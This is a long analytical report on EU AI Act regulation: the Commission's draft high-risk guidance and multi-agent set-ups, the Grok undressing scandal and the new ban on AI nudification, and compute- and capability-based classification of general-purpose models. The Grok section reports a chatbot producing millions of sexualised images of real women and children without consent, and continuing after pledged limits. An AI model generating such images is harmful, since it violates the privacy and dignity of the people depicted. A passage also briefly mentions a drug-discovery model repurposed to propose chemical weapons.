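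The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) raises a different objection in its statement of 20 July 2026. A foreseeable use outside the intended purpose is misuse, and DIHK finds it hard to tell misuse from intended use once foreseeable uses can become part of the purpose. The distinction still holds for the vendor that forbids use in hiring everywhere, because ranking applicants is foreseeable but clearly outside the purpose. For the silent vendor it mostly disappears, because a purpose as broad as "any office work" leaves almost no foreseeable use outside it. The Commission could have avoided some of the confusion by not borrowing the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" from the definition of misuse.

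DIHK asks for sample wording, a checklist, and examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. These would help small firms under any classification rule. It also wants companies to be able to rely on a self-assessment they documented openly and in good faith, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation. DIHK further proposes keeping productivity tools and decision-support systems out of the high-risk category when people meaningfully oversee them. This is harder to accept because, in the Commission's reading, human involvement can at most help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory.

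Civil-society groups worry about the opposite error. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, a summary by a digital-policy project, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe objects to examples in the guidance that seem to let human oversight remove a system from the high-risk category. People tend to trust a machine's output even when they formally make the decision, a habit known as automation bias. A recruiter given 200 CVs and a shortlist of five may well read only those five. The centre also wants the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose becomes the provider. BSA wants much the same clarification but would like a different answer.

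### Several agents working together

Assistants increasingly work as groups of agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out a series of steps. Suppose the supermarket chain sets up four of them. A mail agent collects applications, and a copying agent puts each CV into a table. A scoring agent, the only one of the four that evaluates applicants, then ranks the rows. A booking agent arranges interviews with the people the recruiter picks.

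Paragraph 75 of the Commission's draft takes the rule that a CV organiser and a scoring module can count as one system and extends it to agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The actions of the agents in this chain do, so the whole set-up is high-risk. Paragraph 76 allows exceptions for parts that are "genuinely separable" and don't structure or feed the outputs that influence the decision. The booking agent should qualify, because it starts work after the recruiter has chosen. The copying agent probably doesn't, because the scoring agent reads its table.

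Paragraph 90 is worded less carefully. It denies the exemptions to a component of a complex system that materially influences a decision in a high-risk use, which matches paragraph 75. But it also denies them to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the whole must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this means even the booking agent would lose its exemption. The Commission refers to paragraph 72 for an explanation, but that paragraph is about natural persons. The Commission almost certainly meant paragraph 75, which includes the missing condition.

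The two trade bodies object to these paragraphs for slightly different reasons. DIHK argues that many agents only move information or handle documents, and should not be presumed high-risk just because several AI components interact. This is a good objection to paragraph 90, which is loosely worded, but paragraph 75 contains no such presumption. DIHK also fears that if the combined set-up profiles people, every system in it may be classified as high-risk, including components from other vendors and open-source projects.

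BSA concentrates on those other vendors. A company could sell a harmless component and become a high-risk provider because a customer further down the chain built it into a hiring system. Paragraph 75 alone doesn't have that result, since it classifies the combined system, whose provider would most naturally be whoever assembled it. Paragraph 90 gives BSA some support because it keeps the component itself high-risk. However, the exemptions matter only to products whose intended purpose is already on the list. The maker of a CV parser for recruiters could lose an exemption, but the maker of a plain text-extraction tool doesn't need one unless it advertises the tool for every purpose and paragraph 12 adds hiring to the tool's list of uses. That explains why BSA objects to the two paragraphs together.

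BSA and DIHK both complain that "material influence" is vague, and BSA adds that it could extend to an entire business process. DLA Piper welcomes the Commission's approach to hiring tools as a clarification, but still expects that authorities may have to judge influence by how employers actually use a product. A provider can't observe that use before selling the product. It can make a good guess for a single ranking tool, but for an agent that customers will connect to software the provider has never seen, it can do little more than state what the agent is for and what it must not be connected to.

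Other lawyers are less troubled. Horion, quoted by Pinsent Masons, considers the treatment of modular systems one of the draft's more practically relevant clarifications. He also expects higher stakes for providers, because a classification can affect downstream companies, including those that take over a provider's duties by modifying or rebranding a system.

### The state of the guidelines

The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and business groups warned that the draft was legally unclear and could classify too many systems as high-risk, according to MLex's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicted that even the non-binding draft would shape how national authorities read Article 6 from 2027. In September, BSA was still asking for changes to paragraph 12. There is no confirmation yet that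 the Commission has adopted the final text planned for the end of the year, so vendors can plan only around the May draft.

Even in its final form, paragraph 12 would not settle when a recruiter's request changes a product's purpose. The Commission has left that question to separate guidelines on Article 25, which it was preparing when it published the draft.

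## Image generators used to undress people without consent

The AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so the vendor of a general assistant can look it up and decide whether to exclude it. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began using a chatbot to remove the clothes from photos of real women and children, a use that was on no such list.

The chatbot was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. Grok has a public account on X. Users could send it someone else's photo with a one-line request, and the account posted the altered picture publicly.

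### What changed, and how many images followed

X gave users a feature for altering real photos on 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Use rose sharply two days later, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 posted in the nine days before. The feature was already available on the last two of those nine days, so the software alone doesn't explain the increase.

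At least 41% of the images were sexual by one estimate, and 65% by another. Conger and her colleagues based the lower figure on 525,000 images from the first week of January. They used one AI model to pick out images of women and a second to judge whether those were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. Applied to the whole period, 41% comes to 1.8 million sexual images of women.

The higher figure is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, which randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over eleven days. The nonprofit's table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, which scales up to about three million images of men, women and children. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to roughly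 23,000.

With a sample of that size, the 65% has a margin of error of within one percentage point. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images. From sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling. The center counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the center did not examine the prompts or original photos, or determine whether anyone had consented. The three million would therefore include a swimsuit photo that a woman had asked Grok to touch up for her. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, a narrower legal category than the one the center used. Still,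 even a small fraction of these totals would be very large by earlier standards. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

### What the company and the regulators did

X first held its users responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a warning from X's Safety account at the start of January that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as for other illegal material. On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

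Under these measures, Grok's account mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. Reuters journalists found in February that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported similar results from another investigation.

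Authorities used whatever law they had:

- Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January under the Online Safety Act, with a possible fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By October it had moved on to deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).
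- The British and Irish data protection authorities opened formal investigations, as did the European Commission, which is acting under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists all three alongside Ofcom's.
- Malaysia was among the countries that banned Grok. Some countries lifted their bans after new safety measures, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

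Victims could also sue. In July, the British MP Jess Asato took xAI to court for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, after users used Grok to make sexualised fakes of her. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, reports that her lawyers consider this the first use of privacy law directly against an AI developer.

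### Why the high-risk list missed it

None of these cases relied on the AI Act's high-risk category. Altering photos for strangers on a social network falls outside the eight areas in Annex III, and an image generator is not a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. The Act's original list of bans, which covered practices such as manipulation and social scoring, didn't include this use either.

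The Act's rule on deepfakes only requires a label, and it did not apply until August 2026. A label protects viewers from being fooled, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues are looking at a fake nude picture of her.

Grok might have counted as high-risk if xAI advertised it for everything and didn't exclude hiring. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's later draft guidelines would then apply, and xAI would have to manage all of Grok's foreseeable misuse, including fake nudes. But protection from fake nudes would then depend on an unrelated use, and the duties don't start until December 2027. Making nude images of people without their consent fell outside the annex's existing areas, so the Commission could not add that use alone and lawmakers had to vote.

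### What the new ban covers

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on AI systems used to undress people without consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the ban to the Council's negotiating position of March 2026 and a parallel text from the Parliament. The final regulation adds two entries to Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

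The ban covers general systems as well as those built for the purpose. Under the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a provider breaks it if the system is intended to make such material, as with the "nudify" apps that advertise it. A provider also breaks it if the system's design, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct observed or reported misuse.

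Having a capability is therefore not illegal in itself. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states that providers may continue developing the technical ability to generate images. It counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse.

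Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed this test for any image that exposed intimate parts. Nudify tools had existed for years, so the misuse was foreseeable. Users needed only one line of text to make such an image, and the blocks were added afterwards. But the ban on adult material does not apply to realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered and nothing sexually explicit happens, so it excludes most bikini and underwear pictures. The published estimates do not separate covered from uncovered bodies, so it is not known how many of the three million images the ban would have applied to. As written, X's own rule against revealing clothing is stricter than the law.

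The ban also doesn't cover most of the people who typed the requests, because it applies to deployers who use a system to make such material, and people acting privately aren't deployers. Criminal law may still apply to them. The AI Act puts the burden on the provider, which is roughly the opposite of what X first said.

### Eleven months

The surge began on 31 December 2025, so the table counts from that day.

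| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the surge began |
|---|---|---|
| X limits image creation to paying users | 8 January | 8 |
| X announces a block on undressing real people | 14 January | 14 |
| EU adopts the ban | 8 July | 189 |
| The amending regulation enters into force | 27 July | 208 |
| The ban applies | 2 December | 336 |

Adoption took 189 days, counting to 8 July, the Official Journal's date for the regulation. Providers then had another 147 days to comply. The European Parliament gives the adoption date as 29 May, which would shorten the first period to 149 days. The 4.4 million images appeared in the first nine days, well before either date.

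This is fast for a European law. The AI Act took from 2021 to 2024. But the speed was partly luck, because a suitable bill was already under negotiation when the scandal broke. The delay also looks shorter because it is counted from the Grok scandal. Fake sexual videos of real people were already a large business in 2023, when lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, and counting from then gives a delay of about three years.

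NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began to apply. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also sent questions under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the apps' availability, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

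### Can a list learn?

Defenders of lists can point out that lawmakers did update this one, and with a general rule. The rule names a harm and makes every provider responsible for it if the harm is foreseeable and the safeguards are poor. A ban on nudify apps alone would not have covered Grok, which xAI never presented as a tool for undressing people. The rule will apply to the next image generator without another vote. It also covers updates to existing generators, because it refers to functions and to misuse that people report after release.

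Adding entries to a list of bans only works for harms that somebody has already identified. If users found a way to make a chatbot clone a relative's voice for fraud, the new entries would not cover it, and lawmakers would have to start again. The ban also came too late for people whose pictures circulated in January, because it did not apply until December.

The critics of lists have the stronger argument on timing, because it's hard to see how any amendment procedure could work fast enough to address a surge that lasted nine days. But it was easy to foresee, even before Grok, that people would use image editors to undress strangers. A broader rule against any serious, foreseeable and reproducible harm would have applied from the start, but companies would have had to guess what counts as serious, with 7% of their turnover at stake. That makes the rule too vague for a ban. The vagueness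 is less of a problem for a duty to test and report, where a wrong guess means a few days of work.

### An assessment on 29 December

Suppose xAI had been obliged to reassess Grok before releasing the new feature. It would have needed answers to four questions:

1. What can users do now that they couldn't do the day before? Testers could have run a few hundred requests on photos of consenting volunteers, reworded each one that Grok refused and counted how often it complied. Tests involving images of children are legally delicate, and the 2026 regulation now leaves room for them where national law provides a defence.
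2. Who will see the results? The same edit does more damage in a public reply than in a private app, because the victim's friends and employer may see it.
3. How much use would change the assessment? Grok made about 35,000 images a day before the surge and 490,000 a day during it. An estimate based on the old traffic would have been out by a factor of fourteen, so xAI would have needed to set a level of use at which it would look again.
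4. How quickly can the company stop the misuse, and everywhere? X took eight days to impose its first limit, and the app and website stayed open. Internal documents cited by Vergnolle suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

The first question alone would probably have exposed the problem within an afternoon. It is less certain that xAI would have held the feature back. According to Asato's lawyers, Grok's internal instructions forbade helping with crime but put no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. One of the lawyers calls this a deliberate choice. If a company is content with what an assessment finds, the assessment has little effect unless a regulator can act on the findings.

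X was already under such a duty. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports, although Grok was either part of X's service or a closely related system. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best approach when authorities could enforce the existing rules more vigorously. This criticism is fair in X's case, but the duty applies only to very large platforms and search engines, so it would not cover a small nudify site. Enforcement hasn't been quick either, since the Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

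The 2026 regulation relies on those reports. Its preamble makes a very large platform's own risk assessment "the first point of entry" for an AI system embedded in that platform, although the Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. If X leaves Grok out of its next report too, the AI Office will have to notice the omission.

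## When a model is classified by its capabilities

The new ban on using AI to undress people in images depends partly on what an image generator can do, but it covers only that use and child sexual abuse material. The AI Act also has general rules that apply to AI models because of their capabilities, whatever their makers say they are for. Lawmakers added these rules to the bill late, after two years of changing their minds.

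### How the second track was added

The Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by intended purpose and had no rules for models without one, such as GPT-3. Boine and Rolnick describe three solutions the Council tried over the next year and a half.

In November 2021, the Council's draft stated that a general-purpose system had no intended purpose, so selling one triggered no duties. A customer that used it for a high-risk purpose would become the provider. If a supermarket chain had used OpenAI's model to rank job applicants, the chain would have had all the duties and OpenAI none.

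The draft of May 2022 took almost the opposite approach. If customers might use a general-purpose system for high-risk purposes, its provider had to meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless the instructions explicitly excluded all such uses. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers would simply add this exclusion to their instructions. Lawmakers later dropped the rule, but paragraph 12 of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines is quite similar, though stricter about how providers word their exclusions.

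The Council's final version came in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept some high-risk duties for general-purpose systems but postponed them until the Commission had worked out how to apply them.

The European Parliament's June 2023 text of the AI Act created a category of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Whatever the model's purpose and however powerful it was, its provider would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, check the training data, keep the model's performance and predictability at an appropriate level throughout its lifecycle, and register it in an EU database.

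The Council and the Parliament reached agreement in December 2023. The final Act has a separate chapter that divides general-purpose models into two tiers. All providers have basic duties, mostly about documentation, while providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models and reduce the risks. Systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The chapter has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

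### A square peg in a round hole

Boine and Rolnick criticize the attempt to fit general-purpose AI into a law about intended purposes. Their best argument is that the high-risk requirements assume a developer chooses a purpose first and then builds the system. For example, the training data must suit the people on whom customers will use the system, and the system must be accurate enough for its purpose. The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants can collect data on applicants. The developer of a general model would have to collect suitable data for exam marking, asylum claims and every other listed use before knowing whether anyone wanted the model for any of them.

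Moving the duties to the customer doesn't help much. Like the supermarket chain, a customer usually can't inspect the training data and would probably have to retrain the model. Many of these customers are schools, courts and local authorities. Boine and Rolnick thought some would ignore the law and others would avoid these models.

They also criticise the drafters for assuming that harm happens to individuals, in sensitive settings, because of bad data. In one of their counterexamples, researchers took an open-source model for discovering medicines and reversed the way it treated toxicity, and it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons. The data was not faulty, and finding molecules was not on any list of high-risk uses.

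Boine and Rolnick wrote in 2023, before the final agreement, which addresses part of their argument. The duties in the models chapter don't depend on a purpose, so a developer can start meeting them before it has any customers. The problem remains for products built on the models, as the dispute over paragraph 12 shows. The medicine-discovery model would fall outside the new chapter too, because it is good at only one kind of task. The Act's second track covers capable models only if they are also general, so a narrow model can be dangerous without being classified as either high-risk or general-purpose.

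### The legal test

A model enters the first tier if it is general-purpose under Article 3(63), which requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. Models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release are exempt. The Act's preamble adds that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which usually means predicting missing or upcoming pieces of text.

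Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, places a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities", as judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model, and checking whether a model meets it would take a lot of testing. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

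The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that a developer would normally know a few weeks before the main training run starts, because developers plan such expensive runs in advance. The model can't be tested at that stage because it doesn't exist yet.

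With its notification, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this:

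- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks, including its autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

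The last two criteria have little to do with capability. A mediocre model inside thousands of products could do a lot of damage through one shared fault, and a test of its abilities wouldn't reveal that risk. Another Joint Research Centre study proposes ways to measure reach. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports the drawbacks acknowledged in the study: more providers would come under the rules, and regulators would need expertise in problems such as bias and misinformation. Reach also depends on customers, so a model could enter the tier without changing.

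### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a language model from two numbers, as Erben and colleagues explain. One is the number of parameters, and the other is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model learns from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six:

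training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Invented model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Large, but using a tenth of its parameters at a time | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

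A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The medium model would cross it if trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15. The third model has the same total size as the second but is far below the threshold, because only the active parameters count. Many developers build models this way to save money.

The formula leaves out some operations, such as the extra ones that long texts require, but it is good enough for most purposes. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

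The other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieved, which is usually between 20% and 60%. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model could therefore be estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, and only the second figure would put it in the systemic-risk tier. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers report both figures and use their geometric mean, which in this example is about 9.4 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

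Agreeing on which operations to count is harder. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each training move but only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on what the program could do at the time. They would leave out the compute used to generate data that any developer could reuse, such as text that another model has written. This rule is sensible, but it means a small model can learn from one trained with far more compute without that compute counting toward its total.

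### The guidelines of July 2025

The Act doesn't give a compute figure for the first tier, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, and the figure is only an indication.

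The 10^23 FLOP figure roughly matches the billion parameters in the preamble, since a model of that size would reach it when trained on about 17 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that the Commission's eight examples have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is low enough that a model that runs on an ordinary laptop can be general-purpose in the legal sense.

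Compute shows only that a model is big enough for the first tier, so a human still has to look at what the model does. According to the news site PYMNTS, a model that only transcribes speech remains outside the definition even if its training took ten times the indicative amount of compute, because it isn't general.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out that amount, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that becomes a provider in this way has duties only for the modification.

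Few companies that modify a model will use a third as much compute as its original training took. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of that model, in which it learned from example answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the main training run.

A modification can matter a great deal even if it uses less than a third of the original model's compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that taught it to reason step by step, which is a quarter of what it spent on the underlying model. If a different company had done the later training, the Commission's rule would have treated that company as only a modifier, even though this stage gave the model its most important new ability.

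In another Joint Research Centre study, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing a model's behaviour before and after a modification. A regulator could give both versions the same questions and look for changes in their abilities or in individual answers. This would catch a case like R1. But they found it hard to say how much change makes a model new, whereas a compute limit at least lets a company know before it begins whether its modified model will count as new.

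### What compute predicts and what it misses

Training compute is a reasonable guide to how good a language model is overall. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which those with more compute were better at predicting the next piece of text. Compute also helps predict average results across many tasks. It is much worse at predicting results on any one task, which is a problem for safety rules because regulators worry about particular abilities, such as writing malware.

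*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available measure for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP mostly affects companies that can afford to comply, not university labs.

The link between compute and ability is getting weaker, partly because training methods improve, so the same ability takes less compute each year. Developers once needed models with about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by training it on carefully made examples, using about 2% more compute. Erben and colleagues add that small models seem less able to apply this kind of reasoning to other subjects, so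 the result doesn't show that size has stopped mattering.

In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a stronger one. The small model gets much of the benefit of the stronger model's large training run, but the compute counted for its own training stays low.

Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model of this kind. Under the Act's preamble, only computation that improves a model before deployment counts, so the computation used to answer a user doesn't. A user who pays for an hour of computation may get a much more capable system than one who pays for a second, though both systems have the same training compute.

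The training compute threshold is mostly a one-time check, because training compute doesn't change when a provider gives a model new tools or when users find better ways to prompt it. The Commission can still designate the model later, but someone first has to notice that it has become more capable.

### Where the threshold should be

The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold, like the list of high-risk uses, through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that dozens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. It doesn't appear to have changed the threshold since.

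People who agree that the threshold is out of date still disagree about which way to move it. Some would lower it because better training methods let a model with less compute do what once took 10^25 FLOP. Others would raise it because too many models might be above it for regulators to examine each one closely. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of that number, for three dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It could examine 25 models fairly closely, but 2,007 would mean about 56 for each employee.

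Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, and reviewing it twice a year, so that the rule covers roughly the ten to twenty most advanced models. This would remove Llama 3.1 405B from the automatic presumption. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate it would catch up with the higher threshold in about a year and a half.

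Whether they are right depends on what the tier is for. If it is meant to give regulators an early look at new abilities, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports this, since it refers to the most advanced models. But raising the threshold makes little sense if the tier is meant to cover every model that could cause large-scale harm, because a model that can help somebody attack a hospital's computers doesn't lose that ability when a better model comes out. Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts, and that newer models can help with defence. That may be true for software, which people can patch, but it is less convincing for threats such as biological weapons.

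A third option is to rely less on compute. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining the results of many benchmarks into a few overall measures of capability and using them to find the most advanced models. This is closer to what Article 51 requires, but the benchmarks can only be run once the model exists.

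### Measuring generality directly

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to do something similar for the first tier by turning the words "significant generality" and "competently" into a score. A shorter account, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

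They began with a list of 14 mental abilities, which other researchers had derived partly from the psychology of human intelligence, and kept the four that seemed most relevant:

- attention and search, such as finding the one relevant clause in a long contract
- comprehension and expression, which means understanding and producing language or other meaningful content
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as working out a rule from a few examples
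- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They left out abilities such as navigation and physical movement, because a model can be useful for many tasks without them. They admit that a different choice would be defensible.

The scores come from a method called Annotated Demand Levels, or ADeLe, which rates the questions before rating the models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with each question rated on 18 scales that start at 0 and go beyond 5. A language model rates the questions by following written instructions, and human reviewers have checked its ratings. A question about how many signatories of a long contract were over 40 might get a 3 for attention and search but only a 1 for quantitative reasoning.

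To measure a model's ability in one area, the researchers group the questions by their level in that area. They discard any question that is harder in some other respect, so that a failure probably reflects the ability they are measuring. The model's score is the level at which it would succeed half the time. If it gets 70% of the level 3 questions right and 30% of those at level 4, its score is about 3.5. Finally, the researchers average the scores across the areas and compare the result with a threshold.

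Burden and colleagues applied this to 15 models. The table shows seven of them. The "distilled" models learned from DeepSeek's R1.

| Model | Average score | General-purpose if the threshold is 3.5? | If it is 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
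| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes |
| o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

The second and third rows are the best evidence here against relying on compute. The two models score almost the same, although one has 58 times as many parameters. To match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 900 trillion tokens, and developers are known to use only dozens of trillions. Within a single family of models, the larger ones did score higher, so compute still predicts something when the training method stays the same. (Burden and colleagues also plot ability against compute, but their scale stops at around 10^22 FLOP, thousands of times too low for the largest Llama model, so the parameter counts are a safer guide.)

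The kind of average makes little difference, as most scores fell by less than 0.1 under one that heavily penalises a weak area. The threshold matters far more, since eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5.

Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, but they write favourably about 4.0, which they think matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model. They name GPT-4o as a model that meets this threshold, but it scores 3.90 in their own table, which is too low.

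This error matters because a threshold of 4.0 would have strange legal results. Only a general-purpose model can be classified as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B would fall into neither category, even though it was trained with almost four times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Even a threshold of 3.0 would exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the model behind the first ChatGPT, the product that persuaded the Parliament to regulate general-purpose models. The Act requires competence at a wide range of tasks, and people were using GPT-3.5 for a very wide range of them.

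The plan for giving the scores a meaning has a similar problem. Burden and colleagues would like to calibrate the scale so that one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a thousand at level 3, and so on. A threshold of 4.0 would then require a model to do what one person in 10,000 can do, which is much more than competence. They haven't done the calibration yet. The top of the scale would be hard to check, since finding one person who succeeds at level 5 could mean testing about 100,000 people. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts.

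One strength of the method is that, unlike a compute figure, it predicts which new questions a model will get right. Given one question that the model will get right and one that it will get wrong, a predictor trained on the ratings identifies which is which at least 85% of the time. Regulators could also add harder questions as models improve, without changing the scale.

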